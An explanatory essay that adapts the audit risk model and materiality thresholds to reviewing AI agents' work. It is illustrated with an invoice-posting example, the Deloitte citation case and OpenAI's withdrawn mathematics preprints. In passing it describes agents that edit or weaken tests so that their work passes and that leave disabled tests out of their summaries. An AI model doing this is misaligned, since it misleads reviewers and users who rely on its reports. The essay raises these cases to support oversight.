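# Using the audit risk model and materiality to decide how much AI agent work to review

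## How auditors decide how much to check

In a financial audit, an accountant who is independent of an organisation examines its financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of errors serious enough to mislead the investors, lenders and others who rely on them. Auditors check only some transactions. They decide how much to check using the audit risk model, which combines the chance that the records contain a serious error, the chance that the organisation's own checks miss it and the chance that the auditor misses it too. They also use materiality, a threshold for how large an error must be before it matters.

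People who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) must similarly decide how much of the agents' work to check before relying on it, because an agent can post thousands of invoices in less time than a person needs to read them. Auditors have had a formal procedure for this decision since the early 1980s and have argued in print about its flaws ever since.

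### What an audit promises

An auditor promises reasonable assurance. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor gathers evidence until the risk of giving a wrong opinion is acceptably low.

More work cannot remove all uncertainty from an audit. Accounts contain estimates on which competent people can differ, and managers may withhold documents or collude to forge them, while auditors have no power of search. Time and money also limit how much auditors can check. *Audit Sampling* (Briner, 1982) says sampling probably began in the Industrial Revolution, when company transactions became too numerous for anyone to examine them all. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator for audits of listed companies. It justifies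 sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that could follow from a wrong conclusion based on a sample. If the harm weighs more, the only alternative is to examine everything.

IFAC does not let auditors skip a procedure because it is slow or expensive if no other procedure would do the same job. A material error found after the audit does not by itself prove that the auditor worked badly, because even a well-run audit will miss some.

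### The three risks and the formula

PCAOB's *AS 1101* gives the current US definition of audit risk: the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on financial statements that contain a material error. For agent work, the equivalent is the risk of accepting work as sound when it contains a material error. Audit risk has three components.

Inherent risk is the chance that the work contains a material error before anyone checks it. Some work is more prone to error. For example, PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, which AS 1101 replaced, says that complex calculations are more likely to be wrong than simple ones and that cash is easier to steal than a stock of coal. Control risk is the chance that existing checks fail to prevent or catch a material error. Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer's own examination misses a material error that got past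 those checks.

The auditor assesses inherent risk and control risk but chooses detection risk. Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and don't depend on the audit. The auditor estimates them from the nature of the accounts and from tests of the company's controls. Detection risk depends on the auditor's own work, so the auditor can lower it by testing more items, using better tests or testing at a better time. The auditor therefore works out how much to check after deciding how much audit risk to accept and estimating inherent risk and control risk.

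In its simplest form the model is a multiplication:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Here AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk, CR is control risk and DR is detection risk. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 50% and thinks the company's controls would miss a material error 40% of the time. The chance that a material error occurs and gets past the controls is 0.50 × 0.40, or 20%. Dividing 5% by 20% gives a detection risk of 25%, so the auditor can accept tests that would miss a material error one time in four. If the controls turn out to be worthless, control risk rises to 100% and the acceptable detection risk falls to 10%, so the auditor needs to do much more testing.

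Under the older PCAOB text, where material errors are possible, an auditor may not skip direct testing by relying entirely on the estimates of inherent and control risk. This holds even if inherent risk is 10% and control risk is 40%, which multiply to 4%, already below the 5% target. An auditor who finds inherent risk too laborious to assess may set it at the maximum instead and do more testing.

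Auditors can choose how literally to take the numbers. PCAOB calls audit risk only "a function of" its components, and its older text let auditors express those components as percentages or on a scale from minimum to maximum. IFAC treats risk assessment as professional judgment rather than precise measurement, and says some auditors find the mathematical model useful in planning.

In the formula, an error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to change a decision by someone relying on the work. Detection risk has two sources. Sampling risk is the risk that the items examined do not represent the rest. Nonsampling risk is the risk that the reviewer misses an error for any other reason, such as failing to recognise it in an item examined. It remains even when the reviewer examines every item.

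### From SAS 39 to the current standards

Auditors were sampling long before the formula existed. According to Briner, American auditors had very little official guidance on sampling before 1972, and specific guidance came only in June 1981, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 (SAS 39). An appendix to SAS 39 contained a risk equation, which Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, traces to an earlier AICPA statement.

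That equation had no term for inherent risk. It multiplied together the risks that internal controls, the auditor's broad comparisons and the auditor's detailed tests would each fail, which implicitly set inherent risk at one, as though a material error were certain. A footnote explained that inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, even if experience showed it to be substantially lower than one. Two years later, the AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (SAS 47, 1983) made inherent risk a separate factor. Leslie thought the change dangerous, because a low estimate of inherent risk now directly reduced the testing, and he proposed a different formula. He also noticed that the 5% audit risk in the SAS 39 appendix, apparently meant as an illustration, seemed to have become a standard. That 5% is a convention that nobody derived from the cost of a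 wrong opinion.

The model has changed little since. AS 1101 replaced the SAS 47 text in the PCAOB's rules for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010. The international standards use the same three risks in ISA 200, and their largest recent change came with ISA 315 (Revised 2019), in force for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2021. The *First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022), by staff of the IAASB, which writes the international standards, says the overall model is unchanged, but auditors must now assess inherent risk and control risk separately, where they could previously assess them together. They also place inherent risk on a spectrum, according to how likely an error is and how large it could be. AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), the Australian standard with identical text, lists the factors that push a risk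 up the spectrum as complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty and susceptibility to bias or fraud.

For agent work, it is useful to assess the risk of errors separately from the risk that checks miss them. A careless agent with strict checks and a careful agent with lax checks may have the same combined risk, but if someone switches off the checks, the careless agent becomes much more dangerous than the careful one.

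In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three more standards, on audit evidence, analytical procedures and how auditors respond to the risks they have assessed. It kept the risk-based framework and chose principles over rules for particular technologies. The consultation is open until December 15, 2026.

### The same terms for an agent's work

Most of the vocabulary carries over without much trouble.

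| In a financial audit | In a review of agent work |
|---|---|
| Financial statements | The agent's finished output |
| Managers, who prepare the statements | The agent, together with the people who instruct and configure it |
| The company's controls | Automated checks: any test, rule, reconciliation or AI reviewer that runs before a person examines the work |
| The auditor | The reviewer, who examines the work and decides whether to accept it |
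| Users, such as investors and lenders | Anyone who makes a decision relying on the work |
| The accounting framework | The instructions or specification for the task |
| The audit opinion | The decision to accept the work, correct it or send it back |

Auditors measure errors in money, so they can add a $300 error to a $9,000 error and compare the total with a limit. A flawed literature summary and a flawed test script have no common unit. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) point out in *Priced, not passed* that most benchmarks for agents have the same problem, because they score tasks as passed or failed or award points against a rubric, so a large miss can count the same as a small one. They built a set of synthetic Brazilian company accounts with planted defects and priced each miss from the fines in Brazilian tax law. The prices still depended on a judgment about the probability that the tax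 authority acts. Under their formula, missing a R$40,000 personal expense booked to the company costs R$3,500 if that probability is 5% and R$28,000 if it is 40%.

They also charged R$250 for every false alarm, a cost that audit risk leaves out. IFAC regards the risk of wrongly rejecting sound accounts as ordinarily insignificant. The usual reasoning is that an auditor who suspects an error will look further and find that the accounts are sound. This is reasonable for a reviewer with one set of accounts, but a reviewer whose tools flag hundreds of items a day may spend most of their time on these further checks.

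Where no price exists, a reviewer can count failures instead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a version of this for research that AI systems produce. Auditors pick contributions at random or by importance, novelty, or signs that no human has reviewed them. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. However, the count treats a failure in a minor experiment the same as a failure in a central one, so auditors have to judge what matters when they choose what to audit.

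A harder problem is the lack of an accounting framework. Auditors define an error as a difference between what the accounts show and what the framework requires. A person who asks an agent for a market analysis has usually written only a paragraph of instructions, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the result satisfies it. Even in accounting, the framework is not enough to judge every task. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 160 bookkeeping tasks at imaginary companies under US accounting rules, and experts still had to write a rubric for each task, with nearly 14 pass-or-fail criteria on average. The rubrics made the results fairly easy to judge, with 92.8% raw agreement when three experts independently marked 1,687 criteria. A reviewer can therefore construct the missing framework, but this takes expert time for every new kind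 of task.

An auditor must be independent of the company, in mind and in appearance, but the person who reviews an agent's work is often the person who assigned it. That person may have written the ambiguous instruction that caused the error, and will tend to read the output with the intended meaning in mind. Having another AI system do the review may not help. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) grades audits of agents by their independence. It gives the lowest grade when an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts attests to its own exceptions. It gives the same grade when an internal audit team repeats the matching with a second agent from the same model family, using the same connections and the provider's logs.

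One advantage of combining the roles is that a reviewer who also runs the agent can reduce inherent risk and control risk, which a company's auditor has to take as given. The reviewer can rewrite the instructions or change the model before the next job, and can add an automated check even to a finished job.

### The invoice batch

Suppose an AI agent has posted 4,000 supplier invoices to a company's ledger, averaging $2,500 each and totaling $10 million. The finance director will use the totals to set the next budget, and a reviewer has to decide whether the batch is good enough for that use. At five minutes per invoice, checking them all would take one person about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks.

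The task is realistic. The benchmark by Benchek and colleagues includes 26 data-entry tasks, which involve posting or updating transactions, journal entries, vendor bills and invoices. The best of the nine models tested met 58.6% of the criteria on those tasks. Across the whole benchmark, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully correct on all eight attempts. Experts planted traps in the material, and one failed criterion can fail a whole task, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary invoices, but they are reason enough not to accept the batch without reviewing it.

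The audit model also suits this batch well. Every invoice has a dollar value, and accounting rules settle most questions about whether a posting is correct, though they are less clear about which budget category an expense belongs in. The model fits less well if the reviewer comes from the finance team that wrote the agent's instructions, because the reviewer is then not independent.

The finance director accepts an audit risk of 5%. In the multiplied form of the model, this means tolerating a material error that occurs and gets past both the automated checks and the reviewer in about five of every hundred batches like this one.

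## Deciding which errors in an agent's work are material

The finance director accepted a 5% audit risk for the invoice batch, but that risk covers only material errors. The reviewer therefore has to decide which errors are material before estimating how likely they are. Auditors judge an error by its effect on a reasonable person relying on the accounts. US courts and accounting boards have described that person in some detail.

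### The reasonable-user test

The legal test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder's family and had five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities, and the two companies recommended the deal to shareholders in a joint statement. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how good the terms were.

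An appeals court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, partly because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway only had to show that the fact would have carried real weight in that decision or, as the Court also put it, significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, not that anyone would have voted differently.

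Under the "total mix" test, whether an omission matters depends on what else the reader knows. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it prominently disclosed National's 34% stake, its five nominees and the jobs they held at National. Because of those disclosures, the Court declined to find the omission so obviously important that no trial was needed. It added that leaving out the stake and the nominees would have been plainly misleading.

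The Court also left it to a trial to decide whether a large difference in valuation was material. The statement showed a market price of $5.25 for some of the securities on offer, but an investment bank had valued them at $3.50 each. At the lower value, the apparent premium for TSC's ordinary shareholders fell from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the premium was 14% at the prices on the day they set the terms.

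Accounting boards use nearly the same test. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which is separate from the IAASB, revised its wording in *Definition of Material* (2018). Information now counts as material if leaving it out, getting it wrong or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence" what the primary users of a company's financial statements decide. The older wording was "could influence", and the board had heard the complaint that almost anything could influence somebody, which is much the same complaint the Court had made about "might".

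"Obscuring" was also new to the definition. The IASB's examples include vague language, information scattered across a document, and material facts hidden among immaterial ones. This matters for agents because they can produce a lot of text. If an agent mentions on page 40 of a report that half the data failed to load, it has disclosed the problem, but most readers will miss it. A reviewer should treat that as an error even if every sentence in the report is true.

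The primary users are existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. Many of them cannot make the company answer their questions, so they have to rely on its published accounts. The IASB assumes that they have a reasonable knowledge of business and study the information diligently, though they may need an adviser for complicated matters. The IPSASB writes accounting rules for governments, and its *Definition of Material* (2025) includes people who receive public services among the primary users. It covers information that users need to hold a government to account as well as to make decisions.

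For agent work, the equivalent reader is competent in their own field and reads the output carefully, but has not seen the agent's logs or opened its sources. A reviewer can't excuse a false figure on the grounds that the user could have looked it up, because the user asked for the work to avoid doing that. But the reviewer needn't worry about a misreading that only a careless person would make.

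### Why a percentage is not enough

Many accountants used to treat an error below 5% as immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), issued in 1999 by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accepted 5% as a first step but said that relying on it alone had no basis in accounting literature or the law. In its example, a company's errors together overstate net income by 4%, and its managers and auditor let them stand because no item is wrong by more than 5%. SAB 99 is the staff's interpretation, not a formal SEC rule.

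The staff listed nine considerations that could make a small error material in a company's accounts. Each has a fairly close equivalent in agent work.

| Consideration in SAB 99 | Example in agent work |
|---|---|
| The item allows precise measurement, or is an estimate | A wrong invoice total is worse than an equally large miss in a sales forecast |
| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | Filling gaps in the data hides a rise in complaints |
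| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Rounding lifts a test result just over the required score |
| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A summary gives a small negative effect as a positive one |
| It concerns an important part of the business | A bug is in the login code and not in a help page |
| It affects compliance with regulation | An edit removes a legally required warning |
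| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | A change makes a service slower than the customer's contract allows |
| It increases managers' pay | An agent edits the test that determines its own score |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | A vague ledger entry hides a payment to a banned supplier |

SEC staff also warned against dismissing small errors that managers make on purpose. Intent does not make an error material, but it can be strong evidence that the error is material, because managers who shift earnings by a small amount presumably think investors will care. An agent's intent is harder to establish. But if an agent weakened a failing test until it passed, a reviewer has enough reason to look at what the test was checking, whatever the agent intended, because the edit removed a warning that someone would have acted on.

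The Supreme Court refused to adopt another numerical cutoff in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). A drug company had argued that reports of harm from its product were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. As the law firm Proskauer explains, the Court rejected that rule and applied the "total mix" test from *TSC*. An agent applies the rejected rule if it summarises a safety trial and leaves out every result that isn't statistically significant.

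### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can apply the test by asking who relies on the work, what decision they use it for, whether correcting the error would change that decision, and whether they can undo the decision.

"Change" should be read broadly, since the shareholders in *TSC* did not have to show that they would have voted the other way. A decision also changes if the user would approve a smaller amount, add a condition or wait for more evidence. The question about undoing the decision is not part of the accounting definitions. A material error is still material if its effects can be reversed, but a reviewer with limited time has good reason to prioritize errors that could cause irreversible harm.

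Suppose an agent rewrites the discount calculation for an online shop, and the team's lead relies on the change to decide whether to release the new version tonight. If the code applies a discount twice whenever a customer enters two coupons, the error is material because the lead would hold the release. A spelling mistake in a code comment is immaterial. Omissions from the agent's summary can also be material. The lead would want to know that the agent had switched off the tests for refunds, but would not care about a renamed variable. The team could restore the old code in minutes, but could not easily recover money from completed orders.

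Errors in a research report are less clear-cut. Suppose a company commissions a report to help it decide whether to open a branch in a town, and will sign a ten-year lease if it goes ahead. Giving the county's population as the town's is a material error if it makes the market look four times as large. So is failing to mention that a competitor has permission to build next door. A wrong page number for an accurate quotation is immaterial, as is leaving out a fourth source that agrees with the three already cited. The lease makes the decision hard to undo, so this report should be reviewed more strictly than one used to choose topics for a meeting.

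The finance director uses the invoice batch's category totals to set next year's budget. Suppose the agent skipped 120 invoices that arrived as scanned images, all from cleaning contractors. At the batch's average of $2,500 each, they are worth $300,000. If the company spent $400,000 on cleaning, the ledger shows only $100,000, and the omission is material because the director could set a cleaning budget that runs out in three months. Posting a $60 courier bill under postage or leaving an optional description field blank is immaterial.

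A reviewer who picks invoices from the 4,000 in the ledger can't find one that the agent failed to post. To find missing invoices, the reviewer has to start from something outside the agent's output, such as the inbox where the invoices arrived or the suppliers' statements. The reviewer also has to look outside the output to find the disabled refund tests and the unmentioned competitor.

Some small errors in the batch are still material. An $1,800 invoice for a manager's family holiday, posted as business travel, would not change the budget, but the director would want to investigate it immediately. SAB 99's consideration about unlawful transactions could also apply.

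The reviewer may also have forgotten some of the batch's users. If the payments team pays whatever the ledger shows as owed, an invoice recorded with the correct amount and category but the wrong supplier does no harm to the budget but sends money to the wrong company. The reviewer could test for both uses, or accept the batch for budgeting only and tell the payments team about that limit.

### Grading errors by severity

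The same questions give a simple severity scale for work that has no natural price. An error is minor if the user's decision would stand after correction. It is material if the decision would change and the user could reverse it with modest effort or expense, and critical if the decision would change and the user could not reverse it. A reviewer of a market report has no equivalent of the tax fines that Theodoro and Theodoro used to price errors, but can usually sort the errors into these three grades.

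Grading errors by severity gives less information than pricing them. Grades can't be added together, so nobody can work out how many minor errors equal a material one. An error's grade can also change with time. The double discount is material while the code awaits release, but critical once thousands of customers have used it. Still, unlike pass-or-fail scores, grades distinguish a misspelled comment from a deleted database.

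A reviewer can test whether an error's grade is reasonable by writing down the decision that the error would change. "The branch might not open" is a reason to call an error material. "The report looks unprofessional" is a weaker reason, though it is stronger if the sloppiness suggests that nobody checked the parts a user can't see. Deloitte and the Australian government had a dispute that centered on whether sloppiness suggested this.

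### Deloitte's citations

In December 2024, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review whether the system behind a welfare compliance scheme was operating as intended. Deloitte dated its final report July 4, 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist passed on an academic's complaints about the report, which appear in correspondence DEWR later released. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they do not exist. It also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a point about system design, though the article argued about excessive conditions on welfare.

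A second query concerned a court case on welfare debts. According to an email in a further release by DEWR, Deloitte attributed two sentences about the government's burden of proof to the judge. The journalist did not find them in the court's orders, which did not contain the cited paragraphs either. Another quotation was in the orders but had the wrong paragraph number, and in three places the citation for the case led to an unrelated migration case.

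Deloitte acknowledged that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. It had used AI tools to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, although DEWR had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. After an internal review under its Chief Risk Officer, Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary and stated that its findings and recommendations were unchanged. DEWR had already written that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis, and had asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the firm would refund part of its fee.

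Deloitte's defence has some force. If the findings came from interviews, internal documents and code analysis, they would still be supported without the false references. But the reasonable-user test is about the reader's decision, not whether Deloitte's conclusions would change. The department was paying for assurance, so it had to decide how far to trust the review. A wrong paragraph number for a genuine quotation is minor, but an invented quotation from a judge is relevant to that decision, especially in a report about whether the government is applying its rules properly.

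The department had checked the footnotes before publication. On July 1, an official sent Deloitte a list of nine broken links and three problems with page numbers. The list included no nonexistent sources, even though the report's second footnote cited one of the invented books. Broken links are easy to find, and correcting all 12 items would have left the serious errors in place.

A later table in DEWR's files lists each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required". The invented book and a newspaper article with the wrong publication date were both marked "Review required". That label is enough for a list of corrections, but to decide whether to rely on the report, the department would also have needed to know which arguments depended on each source.

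Invented references are now common enough that reviewers need a policy for them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. R&D World reports that the flagged papers included 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews. A false reference in a systematic review could be critical because such reviews inform treatment guidelines, while one in a paper's opening remarks may not affect any decision.

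Publishers have treated these errors inconsistently. Only 1.6% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged had been retracted or corrected, and none of the retractions was for the false citations. Yet Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece about academic freedom after its authors, who edited the journal, could not explain its many faulty references. An opinion piece can hold up without some of its references, so the retraction makes more sense as a judgment about whether readers could trust the authors' work.

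### The withdrawn mathematics preprints

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was tiny, but it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others.

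No measure based on the size of the error would have flagged it, because a sign error can be a single wrong character. The users here are mathematicians who want to know whether a result is true and whether they can build on it, so an error that breaks the proof is material. A reviewer could find every new step in the two dependent papers correct and still accept a false conclusion, and the same can happen to anyone who reviews an agent's output one item at a time. In a batch of related work, it makes sense to find out which items the others depend on before grading any of them.

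OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified hypotheses and dependencies and, in one case, updated an old citation. The outdated citation was presumably a minor error. An error in a statement could easily be material, because mathematicians often use a theorem as stated without reading its proof. When only the proof needed repair, the theorem still holds, so the error matters mostly to someone who wants to reuse the argument. Whether a manuscript was withdrawn or revised is therefore only a rough guide to how serious its errors were.

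The 17 affected manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but they are only the ones found within about a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors. Because OpenAI acted quickly, few people can have built on the faulty results. The same sign error would have been much harder to undo after a year of further work.

### Do reviewers know what users care about?

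All of this relies on the reviewer guessing what someone else would decide, and there are reasons to doubt such guesses. SAB 99 mentions two studies that the US accounting board had considered by 1980. One found that auditors disagreed about materiality. The other suggested that many of them used a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income. The SEC staff call the studies contradictory, but they could both be right, because two auditors can follow that rule and still choose thresholds that differ by a factor of two. Neither study compared auditors' judgments with those of the people who use the accounts, but auditors who disagree about the same accounts can't all be right about what matters to investors.

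Judges have the same difficulty. In *TSC*, the trial court declined to rule for Northway without a trial, the appeals court found some of the omissions material as a matter of law, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Court called these judgments "delicate assessments" and thought that whoever hears the evidence should normally make them.

People also have reasons to avoid using their judgment. Companies told the IASB that they treated its disclosure rules as a checklist partly because auditors and regulators were less likely to challenge that approach. A reviewer who expects blame for any missed error will be tempted to call everything material, which produces the excess of trivial information that worried the Supreme Court. The person who set up the agent will be tempted to call errors immaterial, much as companies explaining their own accounting errors to the SEC often argue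 that an error was immaterial even when it exceeded 5% of earnings.

Standard setters have responded with more guidance but have not set a numerical threshold. The IPSASB's draft *Making Materiality Judgments* (2026) is part of a project to adapt the IASB's materiality guidance for the public sector, and it will not be mandatory.

Standard setters have also extended the materiality test to information that can't all be measured in money. The ISSB's *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information* (2024), from the board that writes sustainability disclosure standards, applies the same wording about omitting, misstating or obscuring information to subjects such as climate risk. The IASB has proposed the same wording for management commentary, the part of an annual report in which managers explain the company's performance. A company can't add tonnes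 of carbon to workplace injuries, but it can ask whether an error in either disclosure would influence an investor's decision. This suggests that reviewers of code and research, who also lack a common unit, could use the same test, though it doesn't show that they would apply it correctly.

The user of an agent's work is often a colleague, so the reviewer can ask which errors would matter. This is a large advantage over a company's auditor, who cannot interview every present and future investor. Asking before the review is better than asking afterward, when a deadline may make any error look tolerable. Concrete examples of errors work better than the question "what would be material to you?", because the user may answer that everything is.

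For the invoice batch, the reviewer describes five possible errors to the finance director. The director would change the budget if the cleaning invoices were missing, or if the agent had posted a whole year's software subscriptions as equipment. The misplaced $60 courier bill and a misspelled supplier name would not affect the budget. The director would want to know about the $1,800 family holiday whatever the amount. After ten minutes, the reviewer has a written definition of a material error for this batch instead of a guess.

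## Setting limits for the total of small errors

The finance director doesn't mind one misplaced $60 courier bill, but might mind a thousand of them. Before testing, auditors allow for small errors adding up by setting three monetary limits: overall materiality, performance materiality and a clearly trivial threshold.

### What each limit is for

Overall materiality is the largest total error the finished work could contain without misleading its users. It expresses the reasonable-user test as an amount, and the auditor's opinion can depend on it. In an example from CEAOB (2022), the committee of European audit regulators, an auditor finds one error of €25 million and the company's managers refuse to correct it. The auditor still gives a clean opinion if overall materiality is €30 million, but has to qualify the opinion if it is €20 million.

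Performance materiality is a working limit set below overall materiality to leave room for errors that nobody detects or corrects. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026), which conforms to the international standard ISA 320, explains why this is needed. An auditor who plans only to find errors that are material on their own overlooks the fact that small errors can add up to a material one, and leaves no margin for errors that the tests miss. XRB uses the term "aggregation risk" for the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed overall materiality. The auditor sets performance materiality low enough to keep this risk acceptable. A lower limit requires more work. In another of CEAOB's examples, halving the tolerable error for a test doubles the sample from 40 items to 80.

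Companies often leave errors in their accounts after an auditor finds them. According to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality*, accounting researcher Preeti Choudhary examined about 2,500 public company audits from 2004 to 2015. Companies left every error uncorrected in 41% of the audits and corrected all of them in only 10%. A reviewer can usually get an agent's errors fixed with little resistance, so the reviewer needs the margin mainly for undetected errors.

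The clearly trivial threshold is the size below which auditors need not record an error, because errors that small would not matter even when added up. Under ISA 450, the international standard on evaluating errors, auditors must list every error that is not clearly trivial. If they are unsure whether an error is clearly trivial, they must list it.

### The percentages auditors use

ISA 320 does not set compulsory percentages. XRB suggests, as examples, that an auditor might use 5% of pretax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. The large accounting firms give percentages in their own manuals. *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) compares the manuals of eight of the largest US firms. The manuals were highly consistent on which benchmarks to use, what percentages to apply and what counts as clearly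 trivial. They differed in how to allow for undetected errors when judging the errors already found, which is the problem performance materiality is supposed to address.

CEAOB found less agreement among the four largest firms in Europe. For public-interest companies, one firm normally allowed overall materiality of 5% to 10% of pretax profit, while another allowed 3% to 5%. The choice of benchmark can matter far more than the percentage. In CEAOB's example of an insurer, 5% of pretax profit gives a limit of €100 million, while 0.75% of total assets gives €2.25 billion, and both percentages are typical of what auditors use.

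Auditors' actual limits also varied substantially around 5% of pretax income in 4,284 audits between 2005 and 2015, according to figures that the eight largest firms gave the PCAOB (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019, *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*). Differences in companies' income, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts, so auditors seem to weigh several measures of size rather than just apply one rule.

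Looser limits were associated with fewer audit hours, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. In extreme cases, they were also associated with more restatements, in which a company has to reissue accounts that turned out to be wrong. This doesn't prove that the loose limits caused the restatements, and the PCAOB had picked these audits for inspection partly because they looked risky. But it makes sense that an auditor who tolerates larger errors does less work and finds fewer of them.

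The smaller limits, performance materiality and the clearly trivial threshold, are closer to fixed habits. CEAOB examined 495 audit files, which were not a statistical sample. For existing clients, the four firms' average performance materiality ranged from 63% to 77% of overall materiality. One firm lowered its percentage to 51% in its first year with a client, while another barely changed its own. The clearly trivial threshold was 5% of overall materiality in 84% of the files, and auditors seldom wrote down why.

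CEAOB asked standard setters to provide example percentages and minimum rules for performance materiality. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules work on revising ISA 320, the materiality standard, to start in 2027, with a draft in 2028 and a final standard in 2029.

### Limits for the invoice batch

A company's auditor has to guess what total error would matter to investors, but this reviewer can ask the finance director. Suppose the director keeps a $200,000 reserve in the budget for surprises. An error in the batch total larger than the reserve would force the director to revise the budget, so overall materiality is $200,000, or 2% of the $10 million.

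That is twice the 1% of expenses in XRB's example. It would be loose for published accounts, but is reasonable for an internal budget that the director can change during the year. People who oversee audits may also tolerate larger errors than auditors assume. CEAOB surveyed 247 chairs of audit committees, the board committees that deal with a company's auditor. On average, they considered accounts materially wrong when errors reached 1.7% of revenue, while auditors had used a threshold of 1.0%.

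The reviewer sets the other limits at the common percentages of 75% and 5%.

| Limit | Amount for the batch | What the reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | $200,000 | Deciding whether the batch is good enough for the budget |
| Performance materiality | $150,000 | Planning how much to examine |
| Clearly trivial threshold | $10,000 | Deciding which errors to leave off the list |

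A reviewer who has never checked this agent's work would have good reason to use 50%, which gives a performance materiality of $100,000. Some firms expect auditors to use 50% in their first year with a client.

One set of limits for the whole batch can miss some errors that matter. If the agent posts $100,000 of cleaning invoices as repairs, the batch total is still correct and the error is only half of overall materiality, but the cleaning category, which should be $400,000, is understated by a quarter. ISA 320 lets auditors set lower limits for items like this, although they did so in only 12% of the files that CEAOB examined. If the user budgets by category, the reviewer should probably set lower limits more often than that. An error below the limits can also matter because of its nature, as with the manager's $1,800 family holiday.

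### What a $40 error adds up to

Suppose the agent adds a $40 delivery charge to every invoice, although the suppliers' prices already include delivery. Each error is 1/250 of the clearly trivial threshold. Over the batch, they come to:

4,000 × $40 = $160,000

This is above performance materiality, and it leaves room for only $40,000 of other errors before the batch reaches its overall limit.

Now suppose that every invoice is still wrong by $40, but is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. The errors then mostly cancel. The expected total is zero, and its standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from zero, is:

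$40 × √4,000 ≈ $2,530

About 95% of such batches would have a total error of less than $5,000 in either direction. Both batches contain 4,000 errors of $40, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by the size of the errors.

The errors don't have to be identical to cause trouble. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes:

$40 × √(4,000 × (1 + 3,999ρ))

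With a correlation of 0.01, this is about $16,200, which is above the clearly trivial threshold. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about $50,700. Even a slight tendency for the agent to make the same kind of mistake prevents most of the cancelling.

A reviewer should therefore never apply the clearly trivial threshold to one invoice at a time. The average invoice is for only $2,500, so a reviewer who did that could dismiss an invoice the agent had made up entirely.

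The reviewer should group repeated errors by cause before dismissing any of them. After finding a $40 difference, the reviewer works out why it happened. If the agent applied a delivery rule that caused it, a search of the ledger will show which other invoices have the same charge, often without anyone reading them. The reviewer then compares the group's total with $10,000. A reviewer who has only a sample has to estimate that total.

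Grouping can also hide errors if the reviewer offsets them against each other too early. A $160,000 overstatement of delivery costs and a $160,000 understatement of rent cancel out in the batch total, but both categories are still wrong in the budget. The reviewer should offset errors only within a figure that the user relies on.

Unrelated errors can also add up. Fifteen overstatements of just under $10,000 each total almost $150,000, yet a reviewer using a $10,000 threshold could leave them all off the list. The threshold works only if such errors are rare or tend to cancel out. A reviewer who keeps finding errors just below the threshold should lower it.

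### Whether agents repeat and compound small errors

Evidence suggests that agents' errors are often not isolated, which makes the $40 example relevant in practice. Most of that evidence comes from tasks other than posting invoices.

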